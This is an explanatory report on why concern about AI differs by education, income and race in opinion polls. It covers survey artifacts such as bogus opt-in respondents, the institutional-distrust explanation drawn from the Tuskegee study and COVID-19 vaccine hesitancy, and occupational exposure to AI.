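| Support a local AI data center | 24 | 24 | 21 | 41 |

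Graduates were 9 percentage points more likely than other people to be concerned about AI, a statistically significant difference. People with the highest incomes were, if anything, slightly less concerned than people with the lowest. Graduates were also a little more pessimistic about the number of jobs, while people with very high incomes were less pessimistic.

Graduates were more concerned overall because more of them were "somewhat concerned". Almost identical shares of the two groups were "very concerned" (39% and 38%). Part of the overall difference arises because 3% of people without degrees had no opinion, compared with almost no graduates.

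Party can explain only a little of the gap in concern between graduates and other people, although graduates lean Democratic and Democrats are more concerned about AI. In this poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned, a difference of 11 points. Even if graduates were 20 points more likely than other people to be Democrats and 20 points less likely to be Republicans, which is a generous assumption, party would account for only about 2 points of the 9-point gap (0.2 × 11). Party could explain more of the gap in views on regulation. Democrats were 29 points more likely than Republicans to think the government was doing too little, so by the same calculation party could account for about 6 of the 9 points between graduates and other people.

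Knowledge of AI also explains little of the gap in concern. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to say they knew at least a good amount about AI (55% compared with 39%), and people who felt they knew hardly anything were the least concerned. But if graduates and non-graduates with the same level of knowledge were equally concerned, the gap would be only about 2 points.

Graduates' views of AI seem to depend on whether they are asked about their own lives or about society. 51% of graduates expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 58% of other people, although that gap is at the edge of the margin of error. An earlier Elon University survey asked about AI's effects on society by 2040. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Patterns in the poll data* reports that graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to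 expect mostly negative effects on privacy, elections, wealth inequality and civility.

People with more education and higher incomes have for years been more likely to support developing AI. *General attitudes toward AI*, which describes a survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in January 2019, reports that 57% of graduates and 59% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported it. Education and income were among the main predictors of support.

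None of Quinnipiac's tables shows education and income together, so readers can't use them to distinguish a well-paid electrician from a badly paid teacher. Fox News's finding that 60% of women without degrees had an unfavorable view of AI has the same problem. Women in general are more negative about AI than men, so the figure doesn't show how much lacking a degree mattered.

Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies decision-making, averaged people's concern about 16 possible problems with AI and used a regression to test a dozen traits as predictors of this overall concern. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted it, but income, education and social class did not. The income result agrees with Quinnipiac's poll, in which general concern hardly varied between income bands. The education result is weaker evidence against an effect, because the model also included income, class and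 knowledge of AI. These traits overlap so heavily with education that the regression may be unable to separate their effects.

These comparisons all concern AI in general or its everyday uses, so they don't establish whether rich and poor people differ in their fear of advanced AI. When Quinnipiac University asked about a threat to human survival in September 2026, it used the same "how concerned" scale as in March, when answers barely differed by income. A wide income gap on survival would therefore be surprising, but the subject is different enough that this is only a guess. General concern also isn't a reliable substitute for fear of advanced AI. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

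## The view that the gaps come largely from how surveys are done

Some of the gap between any two groups may come from the survey itself. Careless respondents in online polls tend to claim the same few identities, some groups answer "not sure" more often than others, and groups differ in age. Questions about police cameras also measure a different worry from questions about extinction. Each of these can shift a gap by several points, and most racial gaps in AI surveys are under 10 points.

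### Careless and bogus respondents

Opt-in panels pay a small reward for each completed survey, so some people, whom pollsters call bogus respondents, rush through as many as they can without trying to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (March 2024) describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to hold a license to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. Among respondents who identified as Hispanic, 24% made the claim, compared with 2% of everyone else.

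In January 2024, Pew also asked its own randomly recruited panel questions from another organization's opt-in poll. Among adults under 30, 20% in the opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's panel. In the opt-in poll, 48% of this age group opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's panel.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a larger test from November 2024, in which 11,114 opt-in respondents were asked four trap questions, including whether they had visited the International Space Station and whether they used a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. The rate was 22 percentage points higher among people who identified as Hispanic than among White respondents. Mercer thinks that insincere respondents often falsely claim to be Hispanic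 or young, perhaps because pollsters are eager to interview both groups, so the gap doesn't mean that Hispanic people answer carelessly. Many surveys also ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes-or-no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes.

If some members of a group answer a yes-or-no question at random, the group's result moves toward 50%:

observed share = (1 − b) × t + b × 0.5

Random answers can create a gap between groups that agree. Suppose that 70% of sincere respondents in each of two groups worry about AI. If 5% of the first group answers yes or no at random, its result is 69%. If 25% of the second group does, its result is 65%, 4 points lower. Now suppose that only 10% of sincere respondents in each group want companies to build superhuman AI. The same rates of random answering produce 12% support in the first group and 20% in the second. In both cases, the group with more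 random answers appears friendlier to AI than it is. Minorities also appear friendlier to AI in several surveys.

In real surveys, bogus respondents are less predictable than this. In Mercer's survey, 13% of Hispanic respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, compared with 7% of all respondents. If the careless quarter of the second group always said yes, 78% of that group would appear worried instead of 65%. Many respondents also favored whichever answer they saw first. Putting an answer first raised its share by an average of 6 points among White respondents, 8 among Black respondents and 12 among Hispanic respondents. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the pollster phrases the question and orders the answers, so a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

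Weighting doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on people being who they say they are. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three opt-in samples against government figures on subjects such as food stamps and military service. The average error was 5.8 points for White adults, 7.2 for Black adults and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. In three randomly recruited panels, the errors for Black and Hispanic adults were between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

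Removing suspicious respondents helps. When Mercer dropped everyone who had failed a trap question, the average advantage of the first answer fell from 12 points to 5 among Hispanic respondents. Panels also differ in quality. Enns, Goranson and colleagues put Pew's questions to the survey company Verasight's panel and found it more accurate than all three opt-in samples in Pew's study. They were evaluating Verasight's own product, but their result is a reason not to dismiss every opt-in poll. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling also accepts that opt-in polls can be about right for all adults together. Such a poll can still be wrong about a small group.

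AIPI's June poll had 55 Hispanic respondents from web panels. If they resembled the people in Mercer's unscreened sample, at least 12 would have failed a trap question. AIPI may have screened out some of these people, but in a group this small, even a few who remained would affect the results noticeably.

For Black Americans, the larger problem may be who is missing from the sample. For *Getting the Race Wrong* (2024), Hopkins, Halm and colleagues surveyed Philadelphia Democrats before the city's 2023 mayoral primary. Of the Black respondents they recruited through Facebook, 73% had a college degree, compared with about 16% of Black adults in the government data they used as a baseline. Their online surveys underestimated support for the winner, a Black candidate backed by the party establishment, even after weighting. They didn't pay respondents, and their evidence comes from two cities,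 so paid national panels may do better.

Having too many graduates in a sample matters for surveys about AI because graduates are both more concerned and more hopeful than other people. A pollster who weights education only across the whole sample can leave too many graduates among the Black respondents. Pew Research Center weights education within each racial group, according to *Americans and AI* (2026), which describes the February survey.

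### People who aren't sure

Groups also differ in how many people decline to give an opinion. Leaving out people who were unsure narrows the gap between White and Black adults in Pew's February survey. The table extends this comparison to the other groups, showing how many percentage points less likely each group was than White adults to expect a negative effect, with and without unsure respondents. The calculations use figures published by Gottfried and colleagues.

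| Gap with White adults, in points | Everyone | People with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on society: Black adults | 8 | 6 |
| Effect on society: Hispanic adults | 7 | 5 |
| Effect on society: Asian adults | 19 | 23 |
| Effect on themselves: Black adults | 7 | 5 |
| Effect on themselves: Hispanic adults | 7 | 6 |
| Effect on themselves: Asian adults | 13 | 19 |

"Equally positive and negative" counts as an opinion here, so only people who chose "not sure" drop out.

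The remaining gap between White and Black adults on society could also disappear if unsure Black adults were mostly pessimists who didn't want to say so. If unsure White adults split the same way as White adults who gave an opinion, about 77% of unsure Black adults would have to be pessimists to close the gap. Among Black adults who gave an opinion, 43% were pessimists. A larger share among the unsure is possible, but nothing in the survey suggests one that high.

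Survey methods can hide differences as well as create them. The income gap, for example, grows when people who are unsure are left out. In the same survey, 40% of lower-income adults and 33% of upper-income adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, a gap of 7 points. But 19% of lower-income adults were unsure, compared with 8% of upper-income adults. Among those with an opinion, the figures are 49% and 36%, so the gap nearly doubles. On personal impact, leaving out the unsure widens the gap from 8 points to 17.

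### Differences in age

Black and Hispanic Americans are younger on average than White Americans, so any worry that is more common among young people will look more common in those groups. Age standardization removes this effect by recalculating each group's result as if all groups had the same mix of ages.

The ages in the following illustrative example come from Pew Research Center's *The U.S. Electorate's Changing Racial and Ethnic Makeup*, which covers citizens aged 18 and over. The levels of concern at the youngest and oldest ages come from an April 2023 YouGov poll, which asked about AI ending the human race. The two middle levels are invented values between those two.

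| Age | Concerned, in every group | Share of White voters | Share of Black voters | Share of Hispanic voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 60% | 17% | 22% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 50% | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| 50–64 | 40% | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

Weighting the level of concern at each age by the share of each group's voters who are that age gives 44% for White voters, 46% for Black voters and 48% for Hispanic voters. White and Hispanic voters differ by about 4 points even though people of the same age are equally concerned. If each group had the same age mix as the whole electorate, all three figures would be 45%.

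Age can't explain why White adults are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, however, because young adults are the most pessimistic on that question. Applying the same calculation to the figures for each age band in Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* shows that, based on age alone, 39% of White adults, 40% of Black adults and 41% of Hispanic adults would be pessimistic. Standardizing for age would therefore widen the gaps between White adults and the other two groups to about 9 points each. This assumes that the age pattern is similar in every group and that citizens' ages are a fair guide to those of all adults.

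### Wording

People who are asked a general question about AI have to decide what "AI" means. When Pew Research Center asked adults what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or something from science fiction, and fewer than 1% named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If groups picture different things, they may give different answers even when they agree about each kind of AI. Asian adults use chatbots far more than other groups, so they may be more likely to have chatbots in mind.

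Naming a danger can also create some of the concern that a question is meant to measure. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43% of people were concerned about the human race coming to an end when the question gave no cause. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone concerned about extinction from one cause should also be concerned about extinction in general, so the first figure should be at least as high as the other two. A named danger presumably raises concern most among people who find it easy to imagine, and such people may be more common in some groups than in others.

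A pollster's choice of subject can largely determine which group appears more worried, as the British results on facial recognition and chatbots illustrate. To answer a question about extinction, people have to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet. Their answers about jobs depend partly on what they do for a living, and their answers about biased software depend partly on whether they expect to be treated unfairly.

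But a gap that changes with the subject isn't necessarily a measurement error. People may fear police cameras and like chatbots. The skeptical argument requires evidence that changing the wording of a question changes the gap, and there is little such evidence. YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. One gave no arguments, one mentioned technology leaders' fears, and one added the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, and differences that small could be due to chance. YouGov didn't compare the effect by race or income, so the wording could still have mattered more in some groups.

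### Which gaps survive

Bogus respondents can't explain the racial gaps in Pew Research Center's February survey, because nobody can volunteer for its panel. In Pew's earlier comparison of samples, about 2% of Hispanic adults on randomly recruited panels said yes to 10 or more of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 19% in opt-in samples. Pew also reversed the order of the answers for some respondents in the February survey, so any preference for the first answer should largely cancel out.

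The table shows whether each of the main findings so far comes from a random sample and whether it remains after adjusting for other traits.

| Finding | Random sample | Remains after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans are more optimistic about AI | Yes | Yes |
| Asian people in Britain see more net benefit in most uses of AI | Yes | Yes |
| White Americans are more negative than Black and Hispanic Americans about AI's effect on society | Yes | Not reported, but adjusting for age should widen the gap |
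| White Americans worry least about missing AI's benefits | Yes | Not reported |
| Black people in Britain are more concerned about facial recognition and welfare software | Yes | Uncertain; their lower net benefit scores were not significant after adjustment |
| Poorer Americans are more likely to expect harm in daily life | Yes | Not reported |
| Black Americans are more supportive of building superhuman AI | Unclear; recruited by text message and through a panel | Not reported |
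| Racial differences in AIPI's poll | No | Not reported |

Only the two findings about Asian respondents clearly pass both tests. The differences in AIPI's tables come only from opt-in subgroups, and those for Hispanic voters are especially weak. Black Americans' apparent support for superhuman AI also needs to be confirmed with a random sample, because people who answer at random would inflate support for any unpopular position.

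The gap between White and Black Americans in views of AI's effect on society comes from a random sample, but it is still somewhat uncertain because it barely exceeds its margin of error when respondents who are unsure are excluded. Income probably doesn't explain the gap, since poorer adults are more pessimistic than richer ones and Black Americans have lower incomes on average.

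## The view that distrust of institutions explains the gaps

The best-known proposed explanation for gaps that survey method can't account for comes from research on medicine. It concerns institutional trust, the belief that an organization such as a hospital, government agency or company is competent and will act in one's interest. According to this view, groups that institutions have harmed or neglected have good reason to doubt new technologies and the experts who vouch for them.

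### The argument

Guillemet and Korpan (2025), in *Beyond the blank slate*, make this case for Black women in the United States. Writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, they criticize developers and policymakers who assume that people come to AI with no history. Black women encountered AI after generations of medical abuse and government surveillance, and some AI systems have since given them new reasons for doubt. Facial recognition systems have made errors, and some health care algorithms used past spending to measure medical need, which made Black patients look healthier than they were because less had been spent on their care.

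Guillemet and Korpan call the resulting skepticism rational. Patients can't test a drug or inspect an algorithm themselves, so they rely on whoever recommends it, and the recommender's record is some of the best evidence they have. Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same hospital's assurance. The economists Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) formalized this idea in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*. Everyone in their model starts with the same beliefs about doctors, so differences in trust arise only from what people experience themselves and what they hear about how doctors have treated similar people.

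For trust to explain a gap in concern about AI, it has to be a mediator, a factor that carries the effect of one thing to another. Group membership has to affect trust, and trust has to affect concern. In the simplest case, the part of the gap that trust explains is

gap in concern = gap in trust × effect of trust on concern

Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another trust the institutions behind AI, and that distrust makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to worry. The share who worry should then be 6 points higher in the less trusting group (0.2 × 30). If trust has no effect on worry, a gap in trust of any size can't explain a gap in worry.

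Medical researchers have reported both links. Alsan and Wanamaker cite a survey of 600 African American men, recruited in barber shops, in which medical mistrust was associated with two to three times the odds of delaying checkups, blood pressure tests and cholesterol tests. But men who avoid doctors may differ from other men in many ways, and avoiding doctors may cause mistrust. To find out whether mistrust changes behavior, researchers need an event that suddenly damaged some people's trust more than others'.

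### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972, the U.S. Public Health Service followed about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the effects of untreated syphilis. About two-thirds of the men had the disease. Staff told them they had "bad blood", and most believed they were receiving treatment. The researchers withheld penicillin, which had become the standard treatment by the mid-1940s, and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. The men got physical exams, hot meals and burial payments in return for blood draws, spinal taps and eventually autopsies.

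Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972. Only 74 of the men were still alive, according to *The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Syphilis or its complications had killed 128, and 40 wives and 19 children had been infected.

Alsan and Wanamaker treated the disclosure as a sudden shock to trust. They reasoned that it would most affect people who identified with the victims, namely older Black men who lived near Tuskegee. They therefore tested whether the gap between Black and White men changed more near Tuskegee than far away after 1972. Comparing Black men with White men removed the effects of other changes in those years that affected all men. Comparing by distance was meant to account for changes that affected only Black men, such as the desegregation of hospitals.

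Suppose, using invented numbers, that after 1972 Black men near Tuskegee made 1 fewer doctor visit a year, while White men there made 0.5 more. Far away, both groups made 0.5 more. The gap between Black and White men changed by −1.5 visits near Tuskegee and by 0 far away, so the estimated effect is −1.5 visits a year. Economists call this method a triple difference. Alsan and Wanamaker used a continuous measure of distance instead of two zones, and they repeated the comparison with Black women in place of White men.

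They focused on people aged 45 to 74, who have the most to gain from routine care for chronic illness. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee (a measure of how much distances typically vary), older Black men had 1.29 fewer outpatient contacts with doctors a year relative to White men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20% to 30% from their earlier average. These men were also less likely to enter a hospital but stayed longer when they did, as one would expect if they arrived sicker. Their death rate rose by about 3.5% relative to White men and 7% relative to Black women.

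Alsan and Wanamaker calculated from these estimates that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years. Around 1980, a White man of 45 could expect to live another 29.55 years and a Black man another 25.61, so the disclosure would account for up to about 35% of the difference (1.4 / 3.94).

The fall in doctor visits came mainly from Black men with less education and lower incomes, who had more in common with the victims. This suggests that class can affect how people within one racial group react to the same news. Alsan and Wanamaker compare this with the reaction to a widely seen 1991 video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King. After the video, the share of people who disagreed that police treat Black people as fairly as White people rose by 18% among Black men and 7% among Black women, and fell among White people.

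### Objections to the Tuskegee estimates

Any other change that affected older Black men in that part of the South after 1972 could produce the same pattern. Alsan and Wanamaker tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis with other places as the center. Tuskegee produced a larger effect than 92% to 98% of them, depending on the outcome. The pattern disappeared when they compared White men with White women, or Black women with White women. Loss of access to care is an unlikely cause, because Black Americans' access was improving. The share of older Black men who had seen a medical professional in the past year rose from 54% in 1963–64 to 64% in 1967–68.

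The evidence that trust was the cause is weaker. The national survey Alsan and Wanamaker relied on included questions about doctors only in 1998, according to *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. Black men nearer Tuskegee were more mistrustful that year, by 9 percentage points relative to White men and 12 relative to Black women for each standard deviation of distance, but nobody knows whether they were already more mistrustful in 1971.

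The same post questions why the effect should appear only in men, since Black women knew about Tuskegee too. Alsan and Wanamaker answer that the victims were men, and that most women had already dealt with doctors when they had children, so one piece of news changed their opinion less. This fits their model, but it is hard to test separately from the result it explains.

Another weakness of the calculation of lost years is that the triple difference removes any change that affected Black men equally across the country. It would miss a loss of trust that news of Tuskegee caused everywhere, and it would count the effects of any local problem that got worse near Tuskegee as damage from that news. The estimate for doctor visits near Tuskegee is therefore easier to defend than a figure for Black men's life expectancy nationwide.

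The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2018. Six years later, in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, the economist Robert Kaestner reexamined the data and concluded that the theory rested on unsupported assumptions and that the statistical methods were faulty. Kaestner accepts that the experiment plausibly made Black Americans mistrust medicine, but he thinks the data don't show that it increased Black men's deaths.

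Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published the critique, invited Alsan and Wanamaker to respond. They aren't among those Klein (2026), in *Editor's Notes*, thanks for replying to comments in the journal up to March 2026. The lack of a reply there doesn't mean they concede the point, particularly as Kaestner has been one of the journal's co-editors. The effect on mortality is still in dispute, and it is hard for outsiders to settle because the health data are confidential. The trust explanation for AI doesn't depend on that effect, only on the weaker claim that mistreatment lowers trust and that low trust makes people wary.

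### Memory or present treatment

Some scholars accept that Black Americans mistrust medicine but think Tuskegee gets too much of the blame. When the 2016 paper came out, the historian Susan Reverby told Atlanta Black Star that the paper "makes it look like the reason for mistrust happened a long time ago" (*Tuskegee Experiment to Blame for Drop in Life Expectancy*). On this view, the mistrust comes from how doctors treat Black patients now. Doctors are more likely to misdiagnose them and to manage their pain poorly, so a patient who has never heard of Tuskegee may still have reason to be wary.

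The two accounts are compatible but have different implications. Alsan and Wanamaker set out to measure the effect of one event, and everyday discrimination could have a larger effect even if that event had a large one. If mistrust comes from memory of the event, an apology and better ethics rules might help, and the mistrust should fade as the generation that read the news in 1972 dies. If it comes from how people are treated now, it will last as long as that treatment does, and reassurance about the past will do little.

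The Lown Institute's *No, the Tuskegee Study Is Not the Top Reason Some Black Americans*, an article about doubts over COVID-19 vaccination, disputes researchers' earlier assumption that Tuskegee had made Black Americans unwilling to join medical studies. Those researchers may have gone wrong partly by treating fear and refusal as the same thing. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a questionnaire that separates them, with one scale for how likely people are to take part in research and another, the "Guinea Pig Fear Factor Scale", for their misgivings. Someone can score high on both, because a person who fears being used may still join a trial that offers good care or might help a relative.

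Concern about AI, as surveys measure it, resembles the fear scale, and use of AI resembles the participation scale. A group could distrust the companies behind chatbots and still use chatbots every day.

### COVID-19 vaccination as a test

Like AI, the COVID-19 vaccines were new and quickly developed, and most people had to take experts' word that they were safe. If distrust of institutions makes people wary of new technologies, Black Americans should have been more hesitant than White Americans, and at first they were. *Confidence and Hesitancy During the Early Roll-out of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a research review, cites a Pew survey from November 2020 in which 58% of Black adults said they would probably or definitely not get vaccinated, compared with 39% of White, 37% of Hispanic and 17% of Asian adults. According to the review, most studies found a gap between Black and White respondents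 that shrank over time.

Padamsee, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy Among Black and White Individuals*, followed the same people as this happened. The polling company YouGov interviewed 107 Black and 921 White adults every month from December 2020 to June 2021. Respondents rated how likely they were to get vaccinated from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). From April, anyone who had received a dose counted as a 6.

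Black respondents started at 3.4 and White respondents at 3.9, although with so few people that difference could be chance. By March, Black respondents had overtaken White respondents. Their increase since December was larger than White respondents' by 0.67 points in March, 0.89 in April and 0.71 in June, and all three differences were statistically significant. Black respondents' intentions fell slightly in May, and Padamsee and colleagues speculate that this was because regulators had paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

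The researchers also asked whether people thought the vaccines were safe and effective, and whether they thought them necessary to protect themselves and their community. Belief in safety and effectiveness grew at about the same rate in both groups, but belief that the vaccines were necessary grew faster among Black respondents. Padamsee and colleagues conclude that this helps explain why their willingness to get vaccinated rose faster.

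Their own figures suggest that belief in the need for protection explains only a little of the change. By March, that belief had risen 0.221 points more among Black respondents, and each point of it went with 0.405 points of willingness. Multiplying the two, which is the formula for a mediator's effect, gives 0.09 points, or 13% of the extra 0.67-point rise in willingness. The same calculation for April gives 9%. The true share could be larger, because two survey questions measure a belief imperfectly, but most of the change had some other source.

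The study did not track trust in doctors or government, so it can't show whether trust recovered. Distrust rooted in decades of mistreatment seems unlikely to have vanished between December and March. Many people probably still distrusted health institutions but decided to take the vaccine anyway, after seeing neighbors get it safely or hearing from local leaders they trusted. Padamsee and colleagues attribute both the early caution and the later acceptance to a determination to protect oneself and one's community from neglect.

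The panel is limited because YouGov recruits volunteers. Only about half of the original respondents completed all seven interviews, so the later results may depend on about 55 Black adults. The research review supports the general pattern with a larger set of studies.

Willingness didn't lead to equal vaccination, however. Through May 2021, in the 40 states with reliable figures, White residents were about 1.5 times as likely as Black residents to have had at least one dose. Nationally, the gap grew from 7.2 percentage points on April 1 to 8.8 on June 1, after Black respondents in the panel had become at least as willing as White ones. Black Americans are younger on average, and older people were eligible first, but that should have mattered less as eligibility widened. Padamsee and colleagues point to obstacles such as distant vaccination sites, lack of transportation and inflexible working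 hours. Anyone who saw only the vaccination figures could easily have mistaken poor access for distrust.

Hou and colleagues looked for a lasting effect of Tuskegee itself. They found that the difference in vaccination rates between counties with larger and smaller Black populations narrowed over time, but more slowly in counties closer to Tuskegee. They attribute this to lingering mistrust, but they also note that vaccination rates were lower near Tuskegee whatever the racial makeup of the county. Tuskegee is in the Deep South, where vaccination was low in general, so counties near the town also share a region with its own politics and health services. Comparing counties by their Black population accounts for regional factors that affected everyone equally, but not for problems that were worse for Black residents, such as a shortage of clinics in their neighborhoods.

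The vaccine evidence supports a modest version of the trust explanation. Black Americans were more hesitant when the vaccines were new and they had little information beyond experts' assurances. As other information arrived, the gap in willingness to be vaccinated closed within months. If the same pattern holds for AI, distrust should matter most for systems that people have not yet used, and less for familiar ones like chatbots.

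### From medicine to AI

Trust in medicine and science may not affect everyone in the same way. *The role of race and scientific trust*, a study of support for social distancing during the pandemic, describes as an open question whether trust in science influences support for science-based policies equally across racial groups. Findings about trust in medicine are even harder to apply to AI, which involves software companies and police departments as well as hospitals.

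The link is closest for AI in health care. For *Promise or Peril?* (2026), Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington held workshops with 18 Black adults in a southeastern American city in the summer of 2024. Participants watched videos of a mental health chatbot and of software that estimates pain from a patient's face and discussed how such tools might affect Black patients.

The participants were more enthusiastic about AI than respondents in an earlier national survey. Several of their reasons came from distrust of the health system. They thought AI could give a second opinion when a doctor dismissed a patient's symptoms, a use the researchers compare to armor against biased care. But participants also thought bias in health AI was inevitable and worried about having to trust doctors and hospitals to use it fairly.

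Distrust of doctors can push opinion about AI in either direction. If patients see AI as an alternative to doctors, distrust makes it more attractive. If they see it as another tool that doctors use, they distrust it too. Parker and colleagues cite earlier research by Lee and Rich that points to the second possibility. Black participants in that research who mistrusted doctors and nurses thought health AI was just as untrustworthy and unfair as human providers. Even that result falls short of the simple prediction, because they rated AI no worse than people. Patients who expect unfair treatment from both have little reason to be especially concerned about AI.

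Distrust also doesn't necessarily keep people away from AI. Parker and colleagues describe a Johns Hopkins study of screening for diabetic eye disease, in which clinics that used AI screened a larger share of their Black patients each year than clinics that didn't. As with vaccines, convenience may matter more than opinions about the technology.

A study of 18 people can show what kinds of reasoning exist but not how common they are. The researchers work at Google and recruited from a pool of people who had agreed to take part in the company's studies. Of the 147 people who answered the announcement, 47 met the criteria, which included an interest in racial equity in health and either some familiarity with AI or some experience in health care. The most distrustful people are unlikely to have joined Google's pool, so the group's enthusiasm is weak evidence about Black adults in general.

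Guillemet and Korpan surveyed 58 Black women across the United States in February and March 2025 and found a similar mixture of hope and distrust.

| Black women's views of AI | Share agreeing (%) |
|---|---|
| Impressed by what AI can do | 94 |
| AI has many beneficial applications | 81 |
| Want to use AI in their own jobs | 73 |
| AI is used to spy on people | 67 |
| Anxious about AI's future use | 53 |
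| People who create AI don't care about their community's well-being | 45 |
| Support military use of AI | 42 |
| Support use of AI by law enforcement | 15 |
| Organizations use AI ethically | 6 |

The women were keen to use AI themselves and far less keen for the police to use it. Those who reported harm from institutions were much more likely to mistrust AI, as the trust explanation predicts.

Guillemet and Korpan call institutional mistrust the primary driver of skepticism, but their data can't establish that. They recruited through community and personal networks and describe the study as preliminary. Even a random sample of 58 would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and the 6% who believed organizations use AI ethically amounts to three or four women. The questions used a five-point scale, so some of those who didn't agree may have been neutral. The questionnaire also asked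 about historical trauma, which may have brought past abuses to mind. Only Black women took part, so the survey can't show that they distrust AI more than other groups do; white men, for example, might also rate organizations very low on ethics.

### What the view predicts for AI

If distrust raises concern, less trusting groups should be more worried. Across racial groups in the United States, this does not hold on the broadest question. The table compares the November 2020 vaccine figures with the share of each group that told Pew in February 2026 that AI would have a negative effect on society.

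| | Probably or definitely would not get vaccinated (%) | Expect AI to have a negative effect on society (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults | 58 | 35 |
| White adults | 39 | 43 |
| Hispanic adults | 37 | 36 |
| Asian adults | 17 | 24 |

Asian adults were the least wary of both vaccines and AI. But Black adults were by far the most hesitant about vaccines, and they are less pessimistic about AI than White adults. If the same distrust explained both attitudes, Black adults should also be the most wary of AI. Distrust might still raise their concern about AI while something else lowers it by more, but then distrust would make the gap that surveys find harder to explain.

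The prediction fits better for uses of AI that institutions control. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, Black respondents were more wary than the public of police facial recognition and welfare software, but not of chatbots. The women in Guillemet and Korpan's survey also distinguished between AI in their own work and AI used by the police. A more careful version of the view would therefore be that people worry about AI controlled by institutions they distrust, which would predict little or no gap for tools they control themselves.

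An explanation based on distrust needs to specify which institution people distrust. A question about AI's effect on society may make people think of technology companies, and a group that distrusts hospitals doesn't necessarily distrust those companies more than other groups do. Quinnipiac's March 2026 results are consistent with the view that distrust of AI's leaders explains the gaps. Graduates were more concerned about AI than other people and more likely to say that its leaders didn't represent their interests, while the lowest and highest income bands differed little on either question. But these results compare whole groups, so they can't show that the people who distrusted AI's leaders were the ones who worried.

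Experts said vaccines were safe, so people who distrusted experts had more reason to worry. But some of the loudest warnings about advanced AI come from researchers and company leaders. People who distrust them may dismiss talk of human extinction as a sales pitch or a distraction from present harms, and therefore report less concern. Distrust of experts could then make the same person more worried about police software and less worried about extinction.

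These refinements make the view more plausible but also easier to fit to any result. Distrust of institutions can explain why Black adults might be more worried than White adults, but distrust of the experts who give the warnings can explain why they might be less worried. To test the view, a researcher has to say beforehand whose trustworthiness is in question and whether distrust should raise or lower concern, and then measure trust and concern in the same people.

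## The view that personal stakes and experience explain the gaps

People may also judge AI by what it is likely to do to them, whatever they think of the institutions behind it. A translator losing clients to software has reason to fear AI, and a shop owner who saves hours on bookkeeping has reason to like it. This would explain why Black respondents in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey could welcome chatbots and worry about police cameras.

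People with more at stake aren't always more worried, because they can stand to gain as well as lose. AI could affect someone's job, treat them unfairly, pollute their neighborhood or make their life easier, and each of these should produce a different pattern of opinion.

### Which jobs are exposed to AI

An occupation is "exposed" to AI if AI could do or speed up much of its work. The best-known estimates come from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Eloundou and colleagues. They started with O*NET, a U.S. government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Some tasks would also need extra software built around the model, and one version of the score gives these half weight:

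exposure = (tasks a language model speeds up alone + 0.5 × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

Suppose an office job has 20 tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for 6 of them, and a model with extra software could do the same for another 8. Those 8 count half, so the job scores (6 + 4) / 20, or 50%. If a model alone could halve the time for only one of a roofer's 20 tasks, writing estimates, the roofer's job scores 5%.

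*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) summarizes results showing that about 80% of workers have more than 10% of their tasks exposed to AI. Exposure peaks in jobs that pay around $90,000 a year and stays high above $100,000. On this measure, well-paid people with desk jobs have the most at stake.

A high score doesn't predict job loss. If a task takes half as long, the employer might cut staff or get more done, and the score is the same either way. The ratings also concern language models as they were in 2023, so they leave out later progress and hardly cover robots.

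### Who worries about their career

Ford and Ford, writing for the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, studied who worries about AI's effect on their career. They used the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, which samples from the bureau's master list of addresses. The survey asked the career question only of people in households that had recently used AI, who made up 4,564 of the 7,209 adults in the analysis. Of those 4,564, 24% chose "I am worried about AI's impact on my career."

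The table shows how much more or less likely some groups of users were to worry, after adjusting for the other traits in the model.

| Group of AI users | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | No college | +9 |
| Graduate degree | No college | +9 |
| Teleworkers | Everyone else | +10 |
| Household income of $150,000 or more | Under $25,000 | −1 (could be chance) |
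| Black | White | −13 |
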